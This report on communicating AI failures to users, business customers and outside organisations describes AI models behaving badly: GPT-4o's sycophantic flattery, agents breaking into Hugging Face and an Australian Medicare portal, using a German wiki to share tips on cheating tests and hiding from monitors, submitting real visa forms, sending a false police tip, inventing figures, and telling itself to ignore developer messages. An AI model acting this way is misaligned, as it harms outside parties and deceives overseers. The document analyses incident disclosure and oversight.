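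The evidence on false alarms is mixed. About three quarters of US tornado warnings in 2008 were false, meaning that nobody confirmed a tornado in the area during the warning. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) compares casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false alarm rates. It estimates that similar tornadoes would cause 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries where the rate was one standard deviation higher. Other differences between the places could explain this, but the effect remained when the rate was measured over different areas and periods.

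Other researchers have found that false alarms have little or no effect on whether people act on warnings. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual false alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether that person took shelter. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) studied South Carolina residents whom officials had urged to evacuate before two hurricanes in 1996, both of which missed the state. The first false alarm had little influence on who evacuated before the second hurricane.

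Simmons and Sutter's result deserves more weight than a simple count of studies would give it, because it is based on casualty figures rather than surveys of what people remember or expect to do. Some survey evidence also supports it, since people in counties with more false alarms took less protective action, even though their estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. The effect is probably real but modest, and too small to justify withholding a warning from people who may lose money.

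An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) suggests that telling people the probability of a problem is better than staying silent. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms didn't significantly change whether they followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions. When the insurer doesn't know whose letter is wrong, it can tell claimants how likely an error is.

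### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

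OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward during training, and people tend to reward agreement. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

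OpenAI did not announce the update because it had expected the changes to be subtle. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that day that recent updates had made the model too "sycophant-y", and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

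For three days, a user whose business plan ChatGPT had praised could not tell whether the plan was good or the model had changed. If OpenAI had briefly announced on Thursday that it had adjusted the model's personality, that user would have had a reason to discount the praise. By Sunday the company knew enough to write a more useful notice: "Since Thursday, ChatGPT has been too quick to agree. If it has encouraged you in a decision about your health, money or relationships, talk to someone else before you act."

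OpenAI's first full explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on Tuesday 29 April. It covered the cause and the planned improvements, and noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but it did not suggest that any of them reconsider the advice they had received. The rollback protected new conversations, but someone who had decided on Saturday to leave a job on ChatGPT's advice might still resign on Wednesday. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations.

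### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's case later that year was harder to describe because three faults overlapped and affected only some requests. From 5 August 2025, some requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for a different purpose. In late August, a misconfiguration made several models occasionally produce stray characters or broken code, and a fault in a compiler (software that translates programs for a particular chip) sometimes made others produce worse wording.

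| | GPT-4o | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Reached users | 24–25 April 2025 | 5 August 2025, with two more faults in late August |
| Share affected | Everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT after the release | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| First official word | 27 April | Late August for Opus 4 and 4.1, 9 September for other models |
| Main explanation | 29 April and 2 May | 17 September |
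| Advice on past output | None | None |

The 16% figure comes from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) and covers one hour on 31 August, after a routine change had sent more requests to the wrong servers. By then, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, programmers were sharing examples of poor answers and speculating that Anthropic was secretly limiting the service or had swapped its models.

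Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, gave customers much better information than rumours did. On 9 September it listed two faults, the affected models and the dates, and denied that Anthropic ever deliberately reduced quality. On 12 September Anthropic added an older model, Opus 3, to the list. A customer who had finished checking old output on the 9th would have had to start again, but that was still better than waiting until the 17th to check anything.

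The notice had two weaknesses. It mentioned "degraded output quality" without describing an error, so a programmer did not know what to look for. It also said the first fault affected a "small percentage" of requests, which made it sound as if it had affected few people. But if 0.8% of requests go wrong at random, someone who sends 50 has a one-in-three chance of getting at least one bad answer. Anthropic later reported that about 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one request sent to the wrong servers.

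Anthropic did not know the causes in mid-August, but it could have posted that users were reporting worse answers, that its own tests had not reproduced the problem, and that it wanted examples. A programmer who read that would have had a reason to test code written by Claude more thoroughly and to save the bad answers as evidence.

### User-facing failures in 2026

The decline in Claude Code's quality in March and April 2026 is the best-documented user-facing failure of that year. Anthropic gave its own account, and Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chip company AMD, did an independent audit. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), her audit covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 actions, and showed the agent increasingly editing code before it had read enough of it.

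Each of the three changes behind the decline would have needed a different notice. After Anthropic reduced the agent's default reasoning effort, it reminded users that they could reverse the change, but most kept the new default. People tend to keep a default even when they know they can change it, so Anthropic helped more users by restoring the old default on 7 April than by telling them how to change the setting.

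Users could have avoided the bug in idle sessions by starting a new session after a break, but nobody could tell them so until engineers had found the cause. Before then, Anthropic could have asked people who complained whether the problem began after a break.

The instruction to keep answers short lasted four days. One of Anthropic's broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality. Few people would detect that in a single answer, so a notice would mainly have helped customers who run the agent thousands of times. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person working with the agent can correct a bad answer immediately, while an automated process may carry the error through several more tasks before it is corrected.

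Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits when it published its explanation on 23 April. The reset compensated people for lost time but did not help them find the faulty code they had already accepted.

Users can do even less when a failure exposes their private data. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites in 53 instances. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported that the links were not publicly listed and that the images came from users who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI got most of the images taken down, but some were still online.

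OpenAI declined to tell Reuters when its agents had posted the images or whether the images identified real people (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether "53" counted images or users. Before training, OpenAI removes names and other details so that nobody can easily trace an image to its owner. This protects users, but it may also prevent OpenAI from telling the users affected.

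A public notice was therefore probably the only way to reach them, and it needed more detail than usual. If OpenAI had given the months when users uploaded the images, most users could have ruled themselves out. The others could have thought about what they had shared and asked for help removing it. Everyone could at least have learned how to opt out of training in future.

### What a business customer needs

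A consumer usually wants to know whether to trust an answer, but a business may need to find the bad answers among thousands it has passed on to its own customers.

| | Consumer | Business customer |
|---|---|---|
| Affected period | The day, in local time | Start and end times, with the time zone |
| Affected system | The product's name | The exact model version, and which services or cloud providers carried it |
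| Affected output | What an error looks like | Request identifiers, or a pattern to search for in its records |
| Past output | Whether to act on it | Whether to recheck it, and which check would reveal the error |
| Until the fix | What to use instead | A setting to change or an earlier version to use |

Suppose the developer of the insurer's model finds a fault on its side. If it reports only that "some requests in the past five days" went wrong, the insurer has to check 100,000 actions, which takes more than 3,300 hours at two minutes each. If the developer gives a two-hour window, that falls to about 1,670 actions, or 56 hours' work. With a list of 40 request identifiers, one person can finish in 80 minutes. The identifiers reveal nothing about policyholders to anyone without the insurer's records, so the developer can send them by ordinary email.

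The developer can't always supply such a list. It can probably trace requests that went to the wrong server, but not answers that a fault made slightly worse at random. In the second case, it can offer at best a time window and a description of typical errors. It should also tell customers what it has ruled out. In April 2026, Anthropic stated that the Claude Code faults had not affected its API, the interface through which companies connect their own software to Claude. Companies that used only the API could therefore stop looking for effects of those faults.

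Microsoft's handling of a fault in its Copilot assistant shows what happens when a notice omits the start time. Copilot had summarised emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders even when the sender had labelled them confidential. Microsoft identified the fault on 21 January 2026 and released a fix in February, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. But TechInformed reported that public copies of Microsoft's notice did not say when the fault began or how many customers and emails it affected. A law firm checking which client emails Copilot had summarised would not know how far back to look. Microsoft did contact some affected users, but this was to check that the fix worked, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Blames Bug For Copilot Exposing Confidential Emails In Summaries*.

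First notices inevitably contain little detail. At 11:02 on 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) named the model and three affected services, and promised an update "when we know more". That was enough for an engineer to move urgent work to another model. Even without knowing the cause, OpenAI could also have included the symptom that prompted the notice and a time for the next update.

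Customers seem to accept this kind of uncertainty. Kris Kang of the software company JetBrains told LeadDev that developers "do not need every internal detail" but do need to hear about changes that affect their work. Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre told LeadDev that developers most value an acknowledgement during an incident, even before anyone knows the cause.

### The insurer's notice to claimants

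By 17:00 on Tuesday, the insurer has confirmed that the fault was in its own policy library and has corrected it. It has found no wrong letters from before 08:40, when it changed the library. Staff saw about 80 home insurance letters an hour, so the insurer probably posted about 200 between 08:40 and 11:15, when the handlers began to hold them. If 15% were wrong, about 30 claimants will receive a wrong decision, but the insurer won't know which ones until Thursday.

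A nervous company might publish this on its website:

> An issue may have affected some customer communications. We are working to fix it. Please review your documents carefully. We apologise for any inconvenience.

A claimant can't do anything with this message, because it does not identify the letter or the error. The insurer should instead email or text the 200 claimants directly:

> **Please don't act on the home insurance letter we posted to you on Tuesday**
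>
> Our AI claims system wrote the letter, which is about claim 48377. About one in seven of the letters it wrote that morning used the wrong part of the policy, so the decision or the amount in yours may be wrong. We are checking them all by hand and will tell you by 17:00 on Thursday whether yours is right.
>
> Until then, please don't book or cancel repairs because of the letter, and don't send back any money we have paid you. If you need an urgent repair, such as stopping a leak, go ahead and keep the receipt. If the letter gives you a deadline, ignore it. We will give you a new one.
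>
> To check that this message is real, call the number on your policy document. We will not ask for your password or bank details.
>
> Helen Marsh, Claims

The letters are in the post, so this message will reach many claimants before their letters do. The insurer should phone anyone who has not given an email address or mobile number.

About 170 of the 200 claimants will turn out to have a correct letter. The message states the odds, so these claimants are less likely to feel misled on Thursday. The insurer must write to them as well as to the other 30, or the 170 will go on ignoring a valid decision, much as many people in Hawaii went on fearing a missile until the correction came.

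Writing only to the affected claimants also limits overreaction. If the insurer emailed 100,000 policyholders and 2% called, it would answer 2,000 calls about 30 wrong letters. If it wrote only to the 200 claimants and half called, it would answer 100. A notice on the website is still useful for confirmation, but it should name the type of letter and the date so other readers can tell they aren't affected.

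The message mentions AI because a claimant who has also asked the agent questions online may want to check those answers, and anyone who disputes the decision should know that a person did not write it. The message leaves out the policy library because claimants would not do anything differently if they knew about it.

### Reasons to withhold details

A company may have good reasons to leave something out of a notice. Few of them justify sending no notice.

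The risk of copycat misuse is a reason not to explain how a fault works. If a certain phrase in a repair bill made the agent approve any payment, the insurer should not publish the phrase. A short delay in telling people could be justified if even a vague notice would send fraudsters looking for the weakness. But the insurer can usually remove that danger by cutting off the agent's access to payments, and then tell people. If it does wait, one named person should set a time for the delay to end.

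Privacy is a reason to omit names, images and the details of anyone's claim. OpenAI was right not to publish the links to its users' pictures. But privacy is a poor reason to keep people uninformed when their own data has leaked, because they are the most entitled to hear about it.

The best reason to leave the cause out of a message to users is that it hasn't been confirmed. If the insurer had told claimants at noon that its supplier's update was to blame, it would have had to withdraw the accusation. But the advice to ignore the letter would have been the same under either explanation, so the insurer didn't need to know the cause before giving it.

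Legal exposure is the reason for silence that companies are least likely to give publicly. A notice can help a claimant's lawyer prove that the insurer knew about the error. But PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts already hold companies responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after he had travelled. The airline argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answer, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Air Canada was liable because the passenger relied on a wrong answer, so an insurer that stays silent may owe more as more claimants do the same. Legal exposure therefore doesn't justify withholding a notice, though it may justify leaving out who was at fault.

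Operators can reasonably say nothing to users and customers about a failure that never reached any of them. If a claims handler catches a wrong letter before posting it, the claimant has nothing to recheck or protect, and a warning would only cause worry.

### How organisations usually respond

Popchanovska and colleagues studied what happens after an AI system fails, using 9,705 media reports from three databases of AI incidents. They classified the responses in 6,893 of the reports. An existing list of ways to reduce AI risk did not cover many of these responses, so they added four categories: correcting or restricting the system, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. The new categories made up between 36.9% and 41.9% of the responses in each database.

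That does not mean organisations usually deny their failures. The added categories include denial, but also useful steps such as withdrawing a faulty system, and the actions of courts and regulators. The data also come from the press, so a company that quietly sent a good message to 200 customers would probably not appear. A reported response may be only a promise, since the researchers did not check whether anyone carried it out.

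Popchanovska and colleagues interpret denial using Timothy Coombs's theory of crisis communication, which groups an organisation's public responses into denying responsibility, playing it down, and rebuilding trust through apology or compensation. They argue that denial can protect a reputation while prolonging the harm, because it delays the feedback that would prompt a fix. Some Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's first response, which they took to mean that nothing was wrong.

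Coombs also says that an organisation should tell people how to protect themselves before it tries to repair its reputation. OpenAI in April 2025 and Anthropic in April 2026 admitted their mistakes, explained the causes in detail and promised better testing, but neither told users which of their old conversations or code to check.

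## Notifying outside organisations and authorities

The owner of a website that an AI agent breaks into may not know that an agent was there or which company was running it, whereas policyholders know they are dealing with the insurer. Often only the company running the agent can explain what happened, and in several incidents in 2026 the company took weeks to do so.

### Four incidents

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice | Channel | Consequence |
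|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July | Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were responsible | 20 July, and publicly the next day | Direct contact, then a public statement | The agents accessed limited private data |
| DseWiki, a German programming wiki | OpenAI's agents used it as a message board from mid-May | Moderators were deleting pages in June. OpenAI staff knew weeks before September, according to Reuters | OpenAI confirmed it publicly on 5 September, after Reuters had reported it | A post on X | More than 15,000 unwanted edits |
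| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | An OpenAI agent got in on 18 June | OpenAI found out on 11 August | 10 September | A general public inbox | Officials had to investigate. They found no evidence of access to patient records |
| Philadelphia police | Claude sent a false tip about a murder in July | Anthropic found out in late September | Early October | A notice to the department, then a public report | The tip ended up marked as spam |

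OpenAI considers the Hugging Face incident an example of prompt disclosure. In a September statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* printed in full, OpenAI said it "immediately started working with Hugging Face" and told the public "the very next day". This is accurate if counted from 20 July, but by then Hugging Face had already found and announced the attack. It had also used its own AI systems to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to Free Press Journal's *What Happened In The Hugging Face Data Breach* (2026).

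*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) explains how OpenAI found out about the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating a break-in to OpenAI's own systems, its staff found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, because its attacker had used them. Hugging Face therefore already knew about the attack when OpenAI notified it, but learned from the notice who the attacker was.

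OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks, but even a warning in June could not have identified Hugging Face as a target. Notifying Hugging Face would have been useful on 16 July, when it announced that autonomous agents had attacked it. If OpenAI had checked its own agents that day, Hugging Face could have asked OpenAI to stop them and list what they had taken. The agents kept attacking OpenAI's systems until 19 July, so Hugging Face could not be sure that their attack on it was over.

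Other organisations needed a notice even more. OpenAI's August technical report mentions further third parties whose publicly exposed credentials the agents had used. Such an organisation may not notice the access, because a login with a valid password looks normal, and it needs to know which password to change.

DseWiki's moderators could see the problem but not its source. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) summarises a report on the incident by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers. According to the report, the agents spent about two months on the largely dormant site, sharing tips for cheating in tests and hiding from monitors. When the moderators began to delete pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers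 inferred that OpenAI's staff had discovered the agents and shut them down, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

A message from OpenAI in June would have let the moderators close the wiki to new accounts for a few days while OpenAI stopped the agents. Instead, the moderators deleted pages by hand. About half of the accounts referred to OpenAI in their names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name, so the moderators could not have been sure that OpenAI was involved.

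OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki incident because it was similar to cases of misalignment it had already shared. But the wiki's moderators needed to know who was writing on their site, even if one more example would add little to what researchers know. OpenAI's statement does not mention notifying them. Reuters also quoted unnamed employees who said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

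The Medicare case began with an internal OpenAI test in which an agent had to find figures on Australia's spending on medicines. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, reports that the agent broke into a government statistics service and gained enough access to write files to the server. OpenAI took 54 days to notice and another 30 to tell the government. When it did, it wrote to a general inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the statistics service, although it had about 75 employees in the country and lobbyists in regular contact with ministers' offices.

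If OpenAI had called on 11 August, Services Australia could have taken the portal offline, searched the server for files the agent had left, and saved its logs. Many organisations delete old logs automatically. One that kept them for 60 days would have lost the record of 18 June on 17 August, six days after OpenAI's discovery and 24 days before its email. OpenAI has since apologised and, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

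The Philadelphia tip was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. In another, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

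If a detective had started investigating the false tip in July, a prompt notice would have stopped the work and protected anyone the tip wrongly implicated. But Anthropic could not have sent one then, because it did not learn of the tip until late September. The police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it. Most of that delay was in detection, so a rule requiring notice within a day of discovery would have saved only a week or two in Philadelphia, compared with 29 days in the Medicare case. Developers also need to detect such actions by their agents sooner.

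### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September, eleven days after confirming the wiki incident, OpenAI announced a procedure for deciding which cases to publish. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers "unexpected or concerning model behavior", whether or not it harmed anyone outside the company. One of the first six reports described an unreleased model that had put instructions in its own summaries to ignore developer messages. In another, a model searched public code for exposed passwords and then invented earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.

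Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the steps:

1. Any employee may flag a suspected case.
2. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it and decide how much investigation it needs.
3. If it needs none, OpenAI aims to publish a report within six business days. If it needs a minor investigation, the target is twelve.
4. A case that needs a larger investigation takes longer. OpenAI expects this to apply mostly to complex cases involving third parties.
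5. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case, but is overruled, can take it to senior leadership.

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but says that security or legal obligations can delay the details. It favours disclosure even when it is unsure whether a case matters.

The main weakness of these targets is that timing is least certain in the cases where an outsider most needs to act. The Medicare breach was discovered on Tuesday 11 August, so six business days would have ended on 19 August and twelve on 27 August, both well before OpenAI wrote to the Australian government. But a break-in at a foreign government's website is a complex case involving a third party, so it would probably have gone to the slowest track, for which Fried and Sabin give no target. The targets also concern public reports, and a victim should hear well before the public does.

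Critics object that OpenAI chooses which cases to disclose. An employee flags the behaviour, colleagues assess it, and an executive settles any disagreement, so nobody outside the company can tell what it has left out. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan before the framework came out that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that lawmakers should expand the existing laws. Stone gives OpenAI some credit for the framework but also wants a legal duty to disclose.

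The criticism is fair, although OpenAI has published embarrassing cases that no US law required it to disclose. By 16 October it had released 19, according to Fortune. It could answer part of the criticism by also publishing how many cases employees flagged and how many the reviewers rejected. An outside evaluator could then read a sample of the rejected ones.

### The October 2026 guidance

The voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October puts outsiders into the response plan. Its ten practices fall into five stages:

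| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical limits on agents. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity. 4. Check that the monitors work, and secure them |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence. 6. Limit the damage and stop the agents responsible |
| Recover | 7. Test and improve the barriers around agents before letting them work again |
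| Report | 8. Work with the people and organisations affected. 9. Tell the government. 10. Inform the public |

Only Practice 8 would have helped in all four cases. The agencies treat coordination with affected parties as a separate task, so a company that has filed a report with the government still has to contact the system's owner.

The agencies advise companies to set criteria in advance for judging an incident's severity, which should spare staff from arguing about it while a victim waits. Companies should also give affected outsiders a way to report incidents to them. A DseWiki moderator who suspected OpenAI in June could then have sent it a few of the account names, and OpenAI could have checked whether its agents were behind them.

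According to Hoefer, the guidance also covers preserving evidence, reconstructing what the agents did and keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter. Johnson (2026) adds in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies want companies to work with independent auditors and to involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart a project.

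Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. One reason, which Stone had already identified, is that the developer holds almost all the evidence a victim needs. A voluntary practice does not change this, because the developer still decides which records to hand over.

The four cases partly support this objection. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own records, and anyone could read the edits on DseWiki. But neither Hugging Face nor DseWiki's readers could see what task the agents had been given, what they did with the information they took, or whether the same agents would come back. The developer can see all of that in its transcripts, but not every effect on the victim's server, so each side needs the other's records to get a full account.

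An outside investigator can bring the two together only with enough access. OpenAI set the terms of the independent review of the Hugging Face attack. According to Nolan, the review covered roughly one week and excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards. An auditor chosen before an incident, with a written right to see the relevant transcripts and share them with victims, would be in a stronger position.

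### Legal duties in December 2026

No single US federal law requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. The rules that come closest are new, and not all of them are in force.

| Rule | Who must be told | What | How soon | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
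| EU code of practice | The same authorities | The same incidents, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authorities | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | 15 days at most, and less for the gravest | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force since January 2026 |
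| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House demand | Federal officials | Incidents involving developers' models | Immediately | Made in October 2026, with no statute behind it |

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls "systemic risk" must report what they know about a serious incident and any measures that might correct it. The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

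Nolan gives the deadlines under Article 55 of the EU AI Act as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents, but the article sets no fixed number. Those figures match the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. The first report gives the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response. Updates follow at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

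If the Hugging Face attack counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the code gave OpenAI until 25 July to report it. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but Fischer and Presta write that the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They also doubt that the attack fits the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it caused no deaths and did not disrupt critical infrastructure. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

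A second doubt is whether Europe's rules cover the unreleased research model that did most of the damage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that they may not. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the answer may depend on how much that model contributed.

Article 73 covers companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. They must report a serious incident as soon as they establish a link to their system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone most high-risk duties until 2 December 2027. Even then, the rules probably wouldn't cover the insurer's agent if it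 worked in Europe, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not handling home insurance claims.

SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to California. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Critical safety incidents are narrowly defined. They include, for example, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

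New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, shorten the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. According to Fischer and Presta, none of the 2026 incidents in which agents escaped their tests has clearly met that definition. A shorter deadline would not have helped the Medicare portal, because the breach probably did not have to be reported.

The White House demand is much broader. According to Hoefer, the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's October disclosures by telling developers to report incidents immediately and repair any damage quickly. Within days it chose Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting to federal officials. A company that wants good relations with the government will probably comply, but immediate reporting is hard to enforce without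 a penalty or a definition of an incident.

Some older laws also require companies to disclose incidents. A US public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). All 50 states also require companies to notify people after certain breaches of personal information.

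### Whom the duties inform

Articles 55 and 73, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all require the developer to report to a public authority, but none of them generally requires it to notify the owner of the system its agent entered. The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki, but would not say when. It was the wiki's moderators, however, who could have closed it to new accounts.

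Some duties require notifying people who can act. California's 24-hour rule can bring in the police or another emergency service in time to prevent an injury. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident in a high-risk system must immediately tell the provider first, then the authorities. This order is sensible because the provider is the company most able to repair the system. But lawmakers have postponed this duty, along with others.

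Data breach laws can require an organisation to tell people that their information has leaked, even when the organisation is itself a victim. If an AI agent breaks into a repair garage's systems and copies customer records, the garage may have to notify its customers, but it may not know which records the agent copied. The agent's developer or deployer might know, but the deadline for notifying customers may pass before they tell the garage.

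Reports to regulators still have value, though they help future victims more than the current one. An authority that receives reports from several developers can notice that agents keep exploiting the same weakness and warn everyone who has it. Hoefer argues that collecting these reports would also show which safeguards work, especially if near misses were included.

Hoefer points out that a detailed report would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor, so legal review can delay notices to victims as well as briefings to staff. A company can avoid this delay by sending the victim a short notice with the necessary facts the same day and giving the authorities a full report when the investigation allows.

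Contracts can require companies that do business together to notify each other of incidents. An insurer, for example, could require its AI developer to telephone within 24 hours of learning that a model has acted outside its instructions in the insurer's systems. But DseWiki had no contract with OpenAI, and Services Australia had not asked OpenAI's agent to visit. Lawmakers would have to create a duty to notify outsiders like these directly when their systems are affected.

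### What a usable notice contains

On Wednesday, the day after the wrong letters, the insurer's engineers are still reading the agent's logs. They find that on Tuesday morning it logged in to a repair garage's booking system, using a password that a mechanic had once included in an email. Nobody had told it to. The garage now needs a notice, and the insurer could write it like this:

| Item | What the insurer writes | What the garage can do with it |
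|---|---|---|
| Times | Our AI claims agent was in your system from 10:20 to 10:34 on Tuesday 10 November, Eastern time. | Search 14 minutes of its own logs instead of a month |
| Systems touched | It used your online booking system, through the account "frontdesk". | Check that account first and keep the rest of the business running |
| Actions taken | It read 31 bookings and moved two, for claims 48102 and 48117. We don't know whether it copied customers' phone numbers. | Put the two bookings back and find out whether it has to warn customers |
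| Logs | We have attached a list of the agent's 46 requests. We will keep the full records for a year. Please save yours too. | Compare the two sets of records and look for anything missing |
| Remaining access | We blocked the agent from your system at 14:10 today, but the password still works. Please change it now. | Close the way in |
| Named contact | Priya Nair, head of security. Call the main number on our website and ask for her. | Check that the notice is genuine and ask questions |

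The message should begin with the most urgent request, which is to change the password. An agent that no longer has access may have left a way in for others, such as a new account or a file that runs a program. The Medicare agent could write files to the server, so Services Australia needed a list of any it had written. Officials could not have known whether the server was safe just from learning that the agent had stopped.

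The insurer should send the notice that afternoon, even though it does not know about the phone numbers. It can admit this in the notice and promise an answer by a set time. A company that delays its notice until it has every detail repeats OpenAI's mistake in Australia.

How the insurer delivers the notice matters as much as its contents. The insurer should telephone the garage's owner, then send the written version, and treat the notice as delivered only when a person has acknowledged it. For a larger organisation, it can look for a security contact, which many websites list in a standard file called "security.txt". If nobody answers, a national cybersecurity agency can often find the right person. Australia's runs a 24-hour hotline, which would have been a better choice than a general inbox. Organisations that might receive such a notice can help by publishing a security contact and making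 sure somebody reads the messages.

A developer with many agents can also send too many notices. Each one makes work for the recipient, and Stone points out that even a failed attempt to break in can leave a security team checking whether anything else happened. If a developer sent notices about 5,000 failed attempts and each took two hours to handle, the recipients would spend 10,000 hours on them, most of it wasted. The developer should telephone at once if an agent got in, changed something or obtained a working password. It could send a national agency a list of the failed attempts to compare with reports from elsewhere.

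The notice should leave out other customers' details and anything about the insurer's monitor that the garage does not need. It should also include permission for the owner to share it with the company that maintains the booking software, which will probably have to help.

The insurer's engineers should keep searching after sending the notice. If they find on Friday that the agent had also logged in on Monday, the insurer has to call the garage again, because its owner has searched only Tuesday's logs.
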